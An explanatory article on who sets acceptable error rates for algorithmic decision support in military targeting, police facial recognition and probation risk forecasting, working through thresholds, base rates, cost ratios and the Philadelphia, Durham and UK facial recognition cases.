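# Who sets acceptable error rates for AI in military targeting, policing and benefit fraud detection

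## What is an error rate, and why must someone choose it?

Armed forces, police forces and benefit agencies use software to help decide whom to strike, whom to stop and whom to investigate. Most of this software is decision support, which means it recommends or ranks and a person makes the formal decision. Every such system wrongly flags some people and misses others it should have flagged. How often it makes each kind of error depends partly on the quality of the software and partly on a setting that someone has to choose. That person may be a vendor's engineer who set a default that nobody later changed.

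The three fields are comparable because in each, an institution searches a large population for a small number of people and must accept that some of those it picks out will be the wrong ones. A mistake may mean a death in military targeting, a stop in the street in policing, or a lost income in benefit fraud detection. The fields also differ in what is publicly known about them. British police forces publish figures for their cameras, while most of what outsiders know about benefit systems comes from audits and inquiries, and most of what they know about military systems comes from leaks.

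### From data to a flag

The software takes data about a case, such as a face in a video frame, a claimant's payment history or an object in a drone image, and calculates a numerical score for how likely the case is to be what the user is looking for. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags the case to an officer, caseworker or analyst.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*, the psychologist borrowed signal detection theory, the theory of thresholds, from the radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) argues that yes-or-no judgements have the same structure in every field. Its examples include whether a plane intends to attack a ship, whether an applicant is legally disabled and whether a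 tax return justifies an audit.

Swets and colleagues illustrate the problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. With the threshold set at 30, the test wrongly flags some healthy eyes (false positives) and misses some diseased ones (false negatives). A better test would make the two ranges overlap less, but moving the threshold on a given test only exchanges one kind of error for the other. In another hypothetical example, doctors who act on a 5 per cent probability of breast cancer find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 women who have none. Acting on a 2 per cent probability finds 95 of every 100 cancers but alarms 50 of every 100 healthy women.

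Measurements on real systems follow the same pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) evaluates live facial recognition software, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watchlist. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the software on street video of 401 recruits, most of them actors and extras, and counted both kinds of error at a range of thresholds.

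| Threshold | People on the watchlist whom the system recognised | People not on the watchlist whom it wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% |

The watchlist in this test held 180,000 images, far more than police use in the street. The laboratory expects a list one tenth as long to produce about a tenth as many false matches. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminated false matches in the test, but it increased the share of wanted faces the system missed from one in sixteen to about one in six.

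No row of that table is neutral. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) says that a threshold reflects how bad the decision-makers think a false positive is compared with a false negative, and that the worse they think false positives are, the higher they will set it. Formulas can turn this comparison into a number, but someone still has to make it.

### Ten per cent of what?

A hypothetical system screens 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom it is meant to find. That share of the population, 1 per cent, is called the base rate. The system correctly flags 90 per cent of the 1,000, or 900 people, and misses the other 100. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the remaining 99,000, or 9,900 people. About 92 per cent of its 10,800 flags are therefore wrong.

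The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags, here 10 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are wrong, here 92 per cent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a "base-rate trap": when targets are rare, a small share of the innocent can easily outnumber all the guilty. A stricter threshold reduces wrong flags but also misses more targets. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the invented system wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the innocent and finds 70 per cent of the targets. Wrong flags drop from 9,900 to 1,980, misses triple to 300, and 74 per cent of the flags are still wrong. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) hold that nobody can decide where a threshold belongs without information about the base rate.

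If an official says the original system has "a 10 per cent error rate", the statement is true in three senses. The system misses 10 per cent of its targets, wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent, and is wrong about 10,000 of the 100,000 people overall. But many listeners will take it to mean that 10 per cent of the flags are wrong, which is false. For that to be true, a system that found the same 900 targets would have to wrongly flag 100 people instead of 9,900, a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. The 10 per cent figure reported for Israeli targeting software in Gaza is ambiguous in the same way. The overall error rate is the least useful of these measures, since software that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 1,000 people, an error rate of 1 per cent.

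The measures are not independent of one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova an identity that holds for any system of this kind. In the terms used here it runs:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × share of targets found

For the invented system, that is 1/99 × 9,900/900 × 0.9, or 10 per cent. Anyone who has three of the four quantities can work out the last, but newspaper readers usually have only one, which is not enough to work out any of the others.

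London's Metropolitan Police and its critics have drawn different error rates from the same six early trials of live facial recognition. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the trials and, according to Good Morning America, could call only eight of 42 matches correct with "absolute confidence". The other 34 make up 81 per cent of the matches. The force preferred to divide by all the faces its cameras had processed, which gave 0.1 per cent, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

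The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, uses the larger denominator. Its *Terminology* (2022) defines the false alert rate as wrong alerts divided by all the people who pass the camera. That rate measures a commuter's chance of being wrongly picked out. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. On those figures, the false alert rate is about 0.0002 per cent and the false discovery rate is 100 per cent, though one match is far too few to predict whether the next would be false. The British Transport Police told Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, that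 they had chosen a "deliberately high threshold" to reduce misidentification.

### How a correctly calculated rate can mislead

Even an error rate with a clear denominator describes a system's performance only under the conditions of the test. If developers test the invented system on a sample in which half the people are targets, 10 per cent of its flags will be wrong. If the same system is then used where only 1 person in 100 is a target, 92 per cent of its flags will be wrong.

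The material may also differ between the test and the field. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that was right about 25 per cent of the time. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that the program was trained on a single surface-to-air missile seen at a slant, then asked to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its confidence stayed at 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. One experimental program doesn't show how accurate systems now in service are, but it does show that a high score is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles the field.

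Buyers of software routinely face this problem. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that many agencies cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because the vendor usually developed the system for another population or task. They cite a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Tech Policy Press points out that the standard test images for facial recognition are clear and uniform, unlike surveillance footage. Results also vary by place and date. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory found a recognition rate of 84 per cent on Oxford Street on one July day and 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later, although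 the mix of recruits also differed between the two days.

A harder difficulty is that nobody may ever learn which flags were right. In the invented example, investigators can discover the 9,900 wrong flags by looking into them, but they will not discover the 100 missed targets, because nobody examines the 89,200 people the system passed over. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which the truth is known only for cases that an earlier decision picked for attention. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers described a close relative of the problem, verification bias, as early as 1983. Bail is the textbook case, since a court that detains a defendant never sees what the defendant would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore observes that accuracy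 calculated from observed outcomes alone may look best where accuracy matters most.

Police can partly solve this problem by testing the system on people whose identity they know. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) states that a force can measure its recognition rate only by putting such people, for example its own officers, on a test watchlist and counting how often the cameras recognise them as they walk past. Without such a test, the absence of confirmed matches in the railway trial could mean that no wanted person walked by, or that several did and the system missed them because its threshold was high.

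Alerts can also stay unresolved. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists eight alerts in Hammersmith on 8 January and classes all eight as true, with seven "confirmed" and one "unconfirmed". Under the College's definition, an alert is confirmed only if an officer has engaged with the person. The force's table therefore counts an unconfirmed match as a success, whereas the 81 per cent figure from the earlier trials counts every match that was not certain as a failure.

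An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expects the Corsight software to give a false alert for 1 person in 1,900, well within the College of Policing's guide figure of 1 in 1,000. For Black women the expected rate is about 1 in 375, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting. The numbers behind this are small (21 false alerts, from ten people), so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the variation between groups was statistically significant. At 55 it was not, because only seven false alerts remained to compare. A stricter threshold therefore makes errors rarer but also makes it harder to tell whether they fall unfairly. The Metropolitan Police have the same problem in live use. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that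 eight of ten false alerts, out of more than three million faces, involved Black people, and that the force considered the sample too small to show an imbalance.

Such gaps can arise without any fault in the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, where a given score means the same probability in both. Using the same threshold for both groups produces false positive rates of 26.7 and 9.3 per cent. Lowering the second group's threshold equalises the rates, but only by wrongly flagging more of that group. Gaps can also arise when the base rates are equal. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models a community that police watch more closely than another. Its members accumulate more arrests and other recorded "risk factors" without being any more dangerous, so a tool that counts such records will raise more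 false alarms about them.

### What "setting the error rate" can mean

An official who claims to have set an error rate may have taken any of four decisions, and different people often take them.

The narrowest decision is where to set the threshold. This is a setting in a configuration menu, and some systems have more than one. In retrospective facial recognition, where police search a stored photograph of an unknown person against a database of known faces, the user can set both a minimum score and the number of matches to return, as the National Physical Laboratory (2025) explains in an evaluation of another product. A fraud team that works through the top fifty names each week also has a threshold, which is the score of the fiftieth name, even if the team doesn't think of it as one.

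Whoever chooses the maximum tolerable error rate is deciding what results to accept. The College of Policing suggests that false alerts should not exceed 0.1 per cent of passers-by in most scenarios, and leaves the acceptable level to the senior responsible officer, the senior police officer who answers for a force's facial recognition system. Setting a threshold does not by itself keep a force under that limit, because false alerts also increase with the size of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory estimates that a threshold of 55 gives one false alert per 57,000 people with a watchlist of 1,800 images and one per 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. The limit is also a share of passers-by rather than of alerts, so at a station with 100,000 passengers a day, 0.1 per cent allows 100 false alerts daily, however few of the alerts are correct.

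Someone must also decide what counts as an error. Police Professional reports that during the early London trials, out-of-date watchlists led officers to stop people whose cases had already concluded. The software had matched the right face, so these stops did not count as matching errors. If a benefit claimant fills in a form wrongly but honestly, flagging the claim is correct when the agency is looking for overpayments and a false positive when it is looking for fraud. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes an experiment in which algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all the plans were viable. An unworkable plan can still name the right target, so counting bad plans would give a different error rate from counting misidentified targets.

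An institution must also decide what happens to the people it flags, and that decision determines how much harm a given error rate does. Swets and colleagues point out that an institution can take stronger action at higher scores. A doctor, for example, may order another scan at one probability and a biopsy at a higher one. The 9,900 people whom the invented system wrongly flags are harmed far more if the agency stops their payments that afternoon than if a caseworker takes a second look at their files. An agency can switch from reviewing files to stopping payments without changing its threshold or its published error rate.

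## How can an agency work out an acceptable rate?

An agency can base an acceptable error rate on the harm each kind of mistake does, the number of cases its staff can handle, how often people make the same mistakes without AI, or a legal standard of proof. The two best-known agencies to have weighed their errors openly are Philadelphia's probation department and Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England. Both wanted to forecast who would commit a serious crime.

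### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose a case has a probability p of being what the agency is looking for. If the agency flags it, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the agency lets the case pass, the expected harm is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging does less harm on average when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN. Rearranging that gives the rule:

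flag the case when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the agency should flag only cases that are more than 90 per cent likely to be true positives. If a false negative is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of this rule. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, gives a lending example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Under this rule, the bank should reject anyone whose chance of being a bad borrower is above one in six.

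The rule works only if the score is a true probability, meaning that nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are genuine. Many scores are not true probabilities. A face-matching score of 60, for example, does not mean a 60 per cent chance that the match is right.

The simple version also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is often untrue. Wheeler, in *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, considers a defendant with a 30 per cent chance of committing a crime before trial, where the average crime costs society $10,000. Release has an expected cost of $3,000, so detention is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The court pays for the jail cell whether or not the defendant would have offended. If detention cost $5,000 and always prevented the crime, the right threshold would be 50 per cent. A court that used the simple rule, with $5,000 as the cost of a wrongful detention and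 $10,000 as the cost of a wrongful release, would set the threshold at 33 per cent and detain too many people.

The hardest input to set is how much worse one type of error is than the other, because their harms rarely come in the same units. Somebody has to decide, for example, how many needless weekly appointments are as bad as one robbery.

### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, which supervised about 50,000 people, asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of them would commit murder. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) reports that department officials, in several conversations with the researchers, described missing a future killer as a very serious error. A false positive worried them much less, since it would mainly mean paying for closer supervision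 and extra services, which might do the person good anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials broadly agreed to treat one missed killer as being as bad as ten false positives. The paper does not mention consulting the people who would be supervised more closely.

The researchers then built a random forest, a model that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and tuned it to make about ten false positives for each false negative. They tested it on some 33,000 cases they had held back. Within two years, prosecutors had charged 345 of these people with murder or attempted murder. The model flagged 2,340 people, and 147 of them were among those charged. A flagged person was about six times as likely to be charged as the average probationer. However, 94 per cent of the flags were wrong, and the model missed 57 per cent of those charged.

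The department never used that model on incoming cases. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the broader tool that the department put into service in March 2009. This tool rates a case as high risk if it forecasts a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime, within two years. It rates a case as moderate risk if it forecasts only lesser offences, and as low risk if it forecasts none. The department's leaders again began with a ratio of ten to one, but the resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise.

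After weeks of reviewing caseloads and staffing, managers had concluded that they could give the closest supervision to about 15 per cent of cases. The modellers therefore tried other ratios until the high-risk group was small enough. The third version of the tool, installed in November 2011, produced 11,700 high-risk false positives and 4,468 false negatives on the development data, a ratio of 2.6 to one.

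Barnes and Hyatt infer from this that the department considered a missed serious offender about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. That doesn't follow, because a ratio of error counts is different from a ratio of harms. The invented system from the previous section made 9,900 false positives and 100 misses at its original threshold, and 1,980 false positives and 300 misses at the stricter one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the total harm is 9,900 + 1,000 = 10,900 units at the first threshold and 1,980 + 3,000 = 4,980 at the second. The agency should choose the second, even though it makes 6.6 false positives per miss there, not ten. The harm ratio determines how many extra false positives are worth accepting to catch one more genuine case. The ratio of total false positives to total misses also depends on the base rate and on how well the software separates the two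 groups. Philadelphia's 2.6 therefore reflects the mix of errors that its staffing allowed, and is weak evidence of how bad its leaders thought a missed crime was.

### Flagging as many as staff can handle

Philadelphia thus ended up using a capacity rule, under which an agency ranks its cases and flags as many from the top as its staff can handle. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only a ranking and a headcount. It also makes sense because flagging a case protects no one if staff have no time to act on it.

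The weakness of this method is that nobody chooses the error rate. At its stricter threshold, the invented system flags 2,680 people, and 74 per cent of the flags are wrong. If the number of real targets halved, and the team still worked through 2,680 names and found 70 per cent of the targets, the share of wrong flags would rise to 87 per cent without anyone deciding to accept more mistakes. Hiring more investigators also raises that share, because the extra names come from further down the list, where real targets are rarer.

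In Philadelphia, capacity even influenced what counted as a serious offender. Barnes and Hyatt explain that forecasting over five years instead of two would have pushed the number of actual serious offenders above the 15 per cent limit. Counting burglary and simple assault as serious offences would also have enlarged the group. Managers later found they had more capacity than expected, because many high-risk forecasts concerned people already under the closest supervision, and slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was incarcerated on any given day. When the researchers ran all three versions of the tool on the same cases from 2001, the share rated high risk rose from 12.0 per cent in the first version to 14.9 per cent in the third, and false positives per false negative rose from 1.5 to 2.0. Barnes and Hyatt call the increase in errors "largely intentional" and attribute it to the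 department's growing comfort with larger high-risk caseloads.

The tool also looked less accurate on the 2001 cases, which had not been used to build it. Only 21 per cent of high-risk forecasts were right, compared with 38 per cent in the development data. Overall accuracy was 57.8 per cent, while labelling everyone low risk would have scored 63.2 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because labelling everyone low risk would miss every serious offender, the error the department most wanted to avoid. Some of the false positives also involved people who committed a serious offence after the forecast period. Within eight years, 45 per cent of the cases rated high risk had been followed by a new serious offence.

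The department kept using the tool but became less open about it. In 2017 its head, Charles Hoyt, said the tool was "performing as expected", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How computers are predicting crime* (2017). He declined to release the annual assessments or a full list of the factors the tool used.

The tool was still in use in February 2020, when The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020) described Darnell Gates, a probationer who had to report every week after his release from jail. He learned only from the newspaper that an algorithm had rated him high risk. The article also cites an affidavit by a former probation officer, who said that for years, when someone rated high risk was arrested on a new charge, the department automatically told the jail not to release them. A county spokesman denied this and said supervisors reviewed every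 such order. Berk said the algorithm was not designed for that purpose and that if people use an algorithm for a different decision, "the warranty doesn't apply anymore". If the affidavit is accurate, the department was keeping people in jail based on a tool whose error balance was chosen on the assumption that a false positive meant extra supervision.

### Durham's worst error

Durham Constabulary built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Geoffrey Barnes, co-author of the Philadelphia report, who had moved to Cambridge. HART used the same technique and three categories as in Philadelphia to advise custody officers, who decide what happens to people after arrest. Only people rated moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution, so a false positive could deprive someone of that chance.

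Urwin (2016) reports in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* that the cost ratios were "decided by the organisation". Sheena Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and Barnes supervised her thesis, so insiders carried out this evaluation. The force most wanted to avoid rating someone low risk who then committed a serious offence. In the development data, the tool made 2.8 high-risk false positives for every false negative. Urwin then checked its forecasts for 14,882 custody events from 2013 against what happened over the following two years, and overall accuracy fell from 68.5 to 62.8 per cent.

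| Model and data | Cases rated high risk | High-risk ratings that were wrong | Serious offenders missed | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia murder model, test cases | 7% | 94% | 57% | 11.1 |
| Philadelphia third version, development data | 16% | 62% | 39% | 2.6 |
| Philadelphia third version, 2001 cases | 15% | 79% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Durham, development data | 17% | 51% | 27% | 2.8 |
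| Durham, 2013 cases | 18% | 66% | 47% | 2.2 |

The force's best-known figure was more reassuring. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes the system as 98 per cent accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error. That figure is based on the roughly 4,500 custody events that the tool rated low risk, of which 108, or 2.4 per cent, led to a serious offence. It excludes more than 700 events that the tool rated moderate risk and that led to a serious offence. Since about 12 per cent of all events led to a serious offence, low-risk ratings assigned at random would have been about 88 per cent accurate by the same measure.

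Durham police stopped using the tool in September 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022). The force said that constantly refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. The campaign group Fair Trials says the force stopped in 2021. Its article *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that the force had used the tool on 12,200 people, some of them several times.

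### Doing no worse than people

Berk told the Inquirer that critics hold such tools to unrealistic standards. He said that what matters is whether the tools forecast behaviour more accurately than judges do, and that they do. On this view, an error rate is acceptable if it is lower than that of the people who now make the decision. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*. They cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 31 direct comparisons as evidence that tools are generally more accurate than unaided judgement, and argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none.

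The method needs a measurement of human error on the same cases, which agencies seldom have. Durham collected one by asking custody officers to make their own forecasts before they saw the tool's. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that the officers and the tool agreed only 55.5 per cent of the time in the early results. The officers avoided both extremes and rated 61.4 per cent of people moderate risk. Thompson reports that, in the preliminary result of the two-year trial, the tool was 53.8 per cent accurate and the officers were 52.2 per cent accurate.

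Fair Trials compared 53.8 per cent accuracy to flipping a coin. Random guessing among three categories would be right a third of the time, but giving everyone the most common rating is a harder baseline to beat. In the 2013 data, 48 per cent of people turned out to be moderate risk, so an officer who rated everyone moderate would have been right almost half the time. If the mix was similar in the later trial, neither the officers nor the tool did much better than that.

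A small difference in overall accuracy can also hide a larger difference in the kinds of error made. When the tool rated someone low risk, it was right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 66.5 per cent for the officers. For a force worried about missed offenders, that gap may matter more than the 1.6-point difference in overall accuracy. Even a tool that is as accurate as officers can do more harm, because officers judge the suspects in front of them while software can screen an entire population, and the same error rate then produces many more wrong flags. Comparing a tool with people can show whether it is an improvement, but not whether either error rate is acceptable.

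### Borrowing a standard from the courts

Courts also have to decide how certain they must be. In civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often express as a probability above 50 per cent. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. The American law professor John Kaplan analysed the criminal standard in much this way in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

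Many lawyers oppose putting a number on legal standards of proof. Laurence Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), objected that a legal system which put a number on reasonable doubt would be announcing how many wrongful convictions it would accept. The US Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause, the standard for an arrest, cannot be reduced to a percentage. Judges who do give numbers disagree with each other. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a federal judge in New York reported that his colleagues' figures for proof beyond reasonable doubt ranged from 76 to 95 per cent.

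Another objection is that a high probability may not be enough. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1 per cent likely to have sneaked in, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against that person on the numbers alone, because none of the evidence is about that person in particular. A milder form of this objection applies to risk scores, which use the person's own record but interpret it according to what other people with similar records did. Those who favour numbers reply that all evidence is a matter of probability, and that a standard without a figure lets each official apply a different threshold. The judges' answers in *Fatico* support the second point.

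Comparison with the courts mainly helps an agency check what a flag can justify. On the test data, a high-risk rating was right 21 per cent of the time in Philadelphia and 34 per cent in Durham, so neither would meet even the civil standard of proof that someone would commit a serious offence. Philadelphia could answer that its tool only decided how closely to supervise people whom a court had already sentenced. Durham was dealing with people who had been arrested but not convicted of the offence in question. A standard of proof also protects only against false positives. An agency that flags nobody below 91 per cent may miss most of the cases it is looking for, and the standard doesn't help it decide whether that is tolerable.

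### Can experts leave the choice to officials?

Each of these methods depends at some point on a judgement about which harms matter and how much. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. He reasoned that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

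Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave others to act on it. The same vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and the scientist who tests it need not know who will receive it. On this view, developers of decision-support systems should supply the probabilities, and officials, who answer to the public, should set the threshold.

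The division is technically feasible. Berk's team built the cost ratio into the model by changing the mix of cases it learned from, so the department had to choose a ratio before it could see a forecast. For standard methods, Elkan instead recommends training the model on the data as they stand and then applying the costs to the probabilities it produces. This lets an official change the threshold without having the model rebuilt, and outsiders can see which part of the result was the official's choice.

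Philadelphia's leaders could not settle on a workable ratio until the modellers had shown them how it would affect caseloads. Officials in that position need developers to set out the errors each option would produce, and the developers' choice of which errors to show will influence the decision.

Rudner had also anticipated the reply, pointing out that someone who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that the risk of error enters long before the final conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, for example, pathologists disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes false alarms about the chemical more likely but reduces the chance of missing a real danger.

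Berk and colleagues made such a choice in the Philadelphia models when they counted anyone charged with murder as a murderer, whether or not a court convicted them. They reasoned that prosecutors often have to drop murder cases because frightened witnesses fail to appear, so counting only convictions would miss many murderers. But counting charges includes some innocent people, and it means the forecast partly predicts whom the police will arrest. An official who receives only the final probability cannot undo that choice by moving the threshold.

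Developers must also decide how much to test a probability before reporting it. A high-risk rating had a 49 per cent chance of being right on Durham's development data, but 34 per cent on the 2013 cases. An official who based a policy on the first figure would have misjudged how many people it would harm, however carefully they weighed the consequences.

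## Who decides how many false alerts British police cameras may give?

Each police force in England and Wales decides how often its cameras may pick out the wrong person, with advice from a professional body, a measurement laboratory and the company that sells the software. No Act of Parliament sets a limit. By March 2026 at least 13 forces had used live facial recognition, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

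### One in a thousand

The only national figure comes from the College of Policing, whose March 2022 guidance gives a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent or less "in most scenarios". The guidance is part of Authorised Professional Practice, the College's official handbook for police work. Officers are expected to have regard to the handbook but may depart from it with good reason, so a force would not break the law merely by having a rate of 0.2 per cent. The College bases the figure on "operational experience to date" and leaves the final decision to each force's senior responsible officer.

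The College does not say which experience it meant, but the figure matches the performance of older software. Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that earlier versions of NeoFace, the program that the Japanese company NEC supplies to the police in London and South Wales, gave false alerts for about 0.1 per cent of passers-by over four deployments. The Metropolitan Police cited the same rate for its early trials. The guideline therefore probably describes what the software of the time could achieve, and there is no sign that anyone set it by weighing wrongful stops against missed suspects.

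The College gives one reason for keeping false alerts down, which is that there might otherwise be too many to manage. It therefore warns forces and vendors against concentrating on recognising as many wanted people as possible. This resembles the capacity rule that Philadelphia's probation department ended up with, and it has the same drawback. A force can manage more false alerts by sending more officers to stand beside the cameras, but each alert is just as unwelcome to the person wrongly flagged.

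The guidance also says that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the cameras and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist, but by the National Physical Laboratory's rule of thumb the two matter equally.

Below the senior responsible officer, an authorising officer, usually a superintendent or above, approves each deployment. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the London police's policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The authorising officer must refuse any deployment that is not proportionate. To judge this, the officer weighs how far the deployment would serve police objectives, whether it would reassure the public, how it compares with other methods and how far it would interfere with people's rights. The policy does not list the expected number of false alerts as a separate factor, although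 an officer could count it as part of the interference. Once the cameras are running, officers look at each alert and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention.

A Technology Board, which answers to the force's management board, oversees the whole programme. Since November 2019, Lindsey Chiswick, a senior official, has been responsible for live facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police, the country's most prominent user of the cameras. She also leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces and is their main source of police advice on the cameras. The College refers forces that want help with their decisions to the council's facial recognition board.

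### The 2022 tests of the NEC software

In August 2021, the Metropolitan Police obtained Home Office money for the National Physical Laboratory to test the software that the Met and South Wales Police used. The Met said the test plan was designed to reveal any effect on people of a particular race, age or sex.

In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent 405 volunteers, including police cadets as young as 12, through five real police deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in all, among a crowd of roughly 130,000 people. The laboratory later ran the recordings against 178,000 custody photographs to count false matches, and added the volunteers' photographs to count correct ones. It ignored matches involving the crowd because nobody knew who those people were. It reused the recordings in its 2026 evaluation of Corsight's software.

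| Threshold | Volunteers on the watchlist whom the software recognised | Volunteers not on the watchlist whom it wrongly matched | Expected false alert rate with 10,000 faces on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | below 0.004% |

Besides the threshold, NeoFace has settings for how clear, large and front-facing a face must be before the software will try to match it. When the laboratory relaxed these for the London footage, recognition at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85 to 89 per cent, the figure used in the report's summary, and false matches rose from 0.25 to 0.30 per cent. Two forces that both say they operate at 0.60 could therefore get different results from the same program.

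Every row of the table meets the College's guideline, but at 0.56 the errors were spread very unevenly across ethnic groups. The software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the walks and white volunteers 45 per cent. Mansfield found the difference statistically significant. He also used still photographs of the volunteers to estimate error rates for a watchlist of 10,000 with the ethnic mix of the Metropolitan Police's arrests. At 0.56 the software would wrongly flag about 1 in 920 Black women, 1 in 1,000 Black men and 1 in 5,800 white men. A force could therefore meet the guideline for the whole crowd while slightly exceeding it for Black women.

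At a threshold of 0.60, with the relaxed controls, seven volunteers triggered false matches. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were white, but that was too few cases to establish a difference between groups. At 0.62 only one person, a Black woman, was wrongly matched, and at 0.64 nobody was. Mansfield concluded that the software was equitable at 0.6 and above, and recommended that police stay in that range "where operationally possible".

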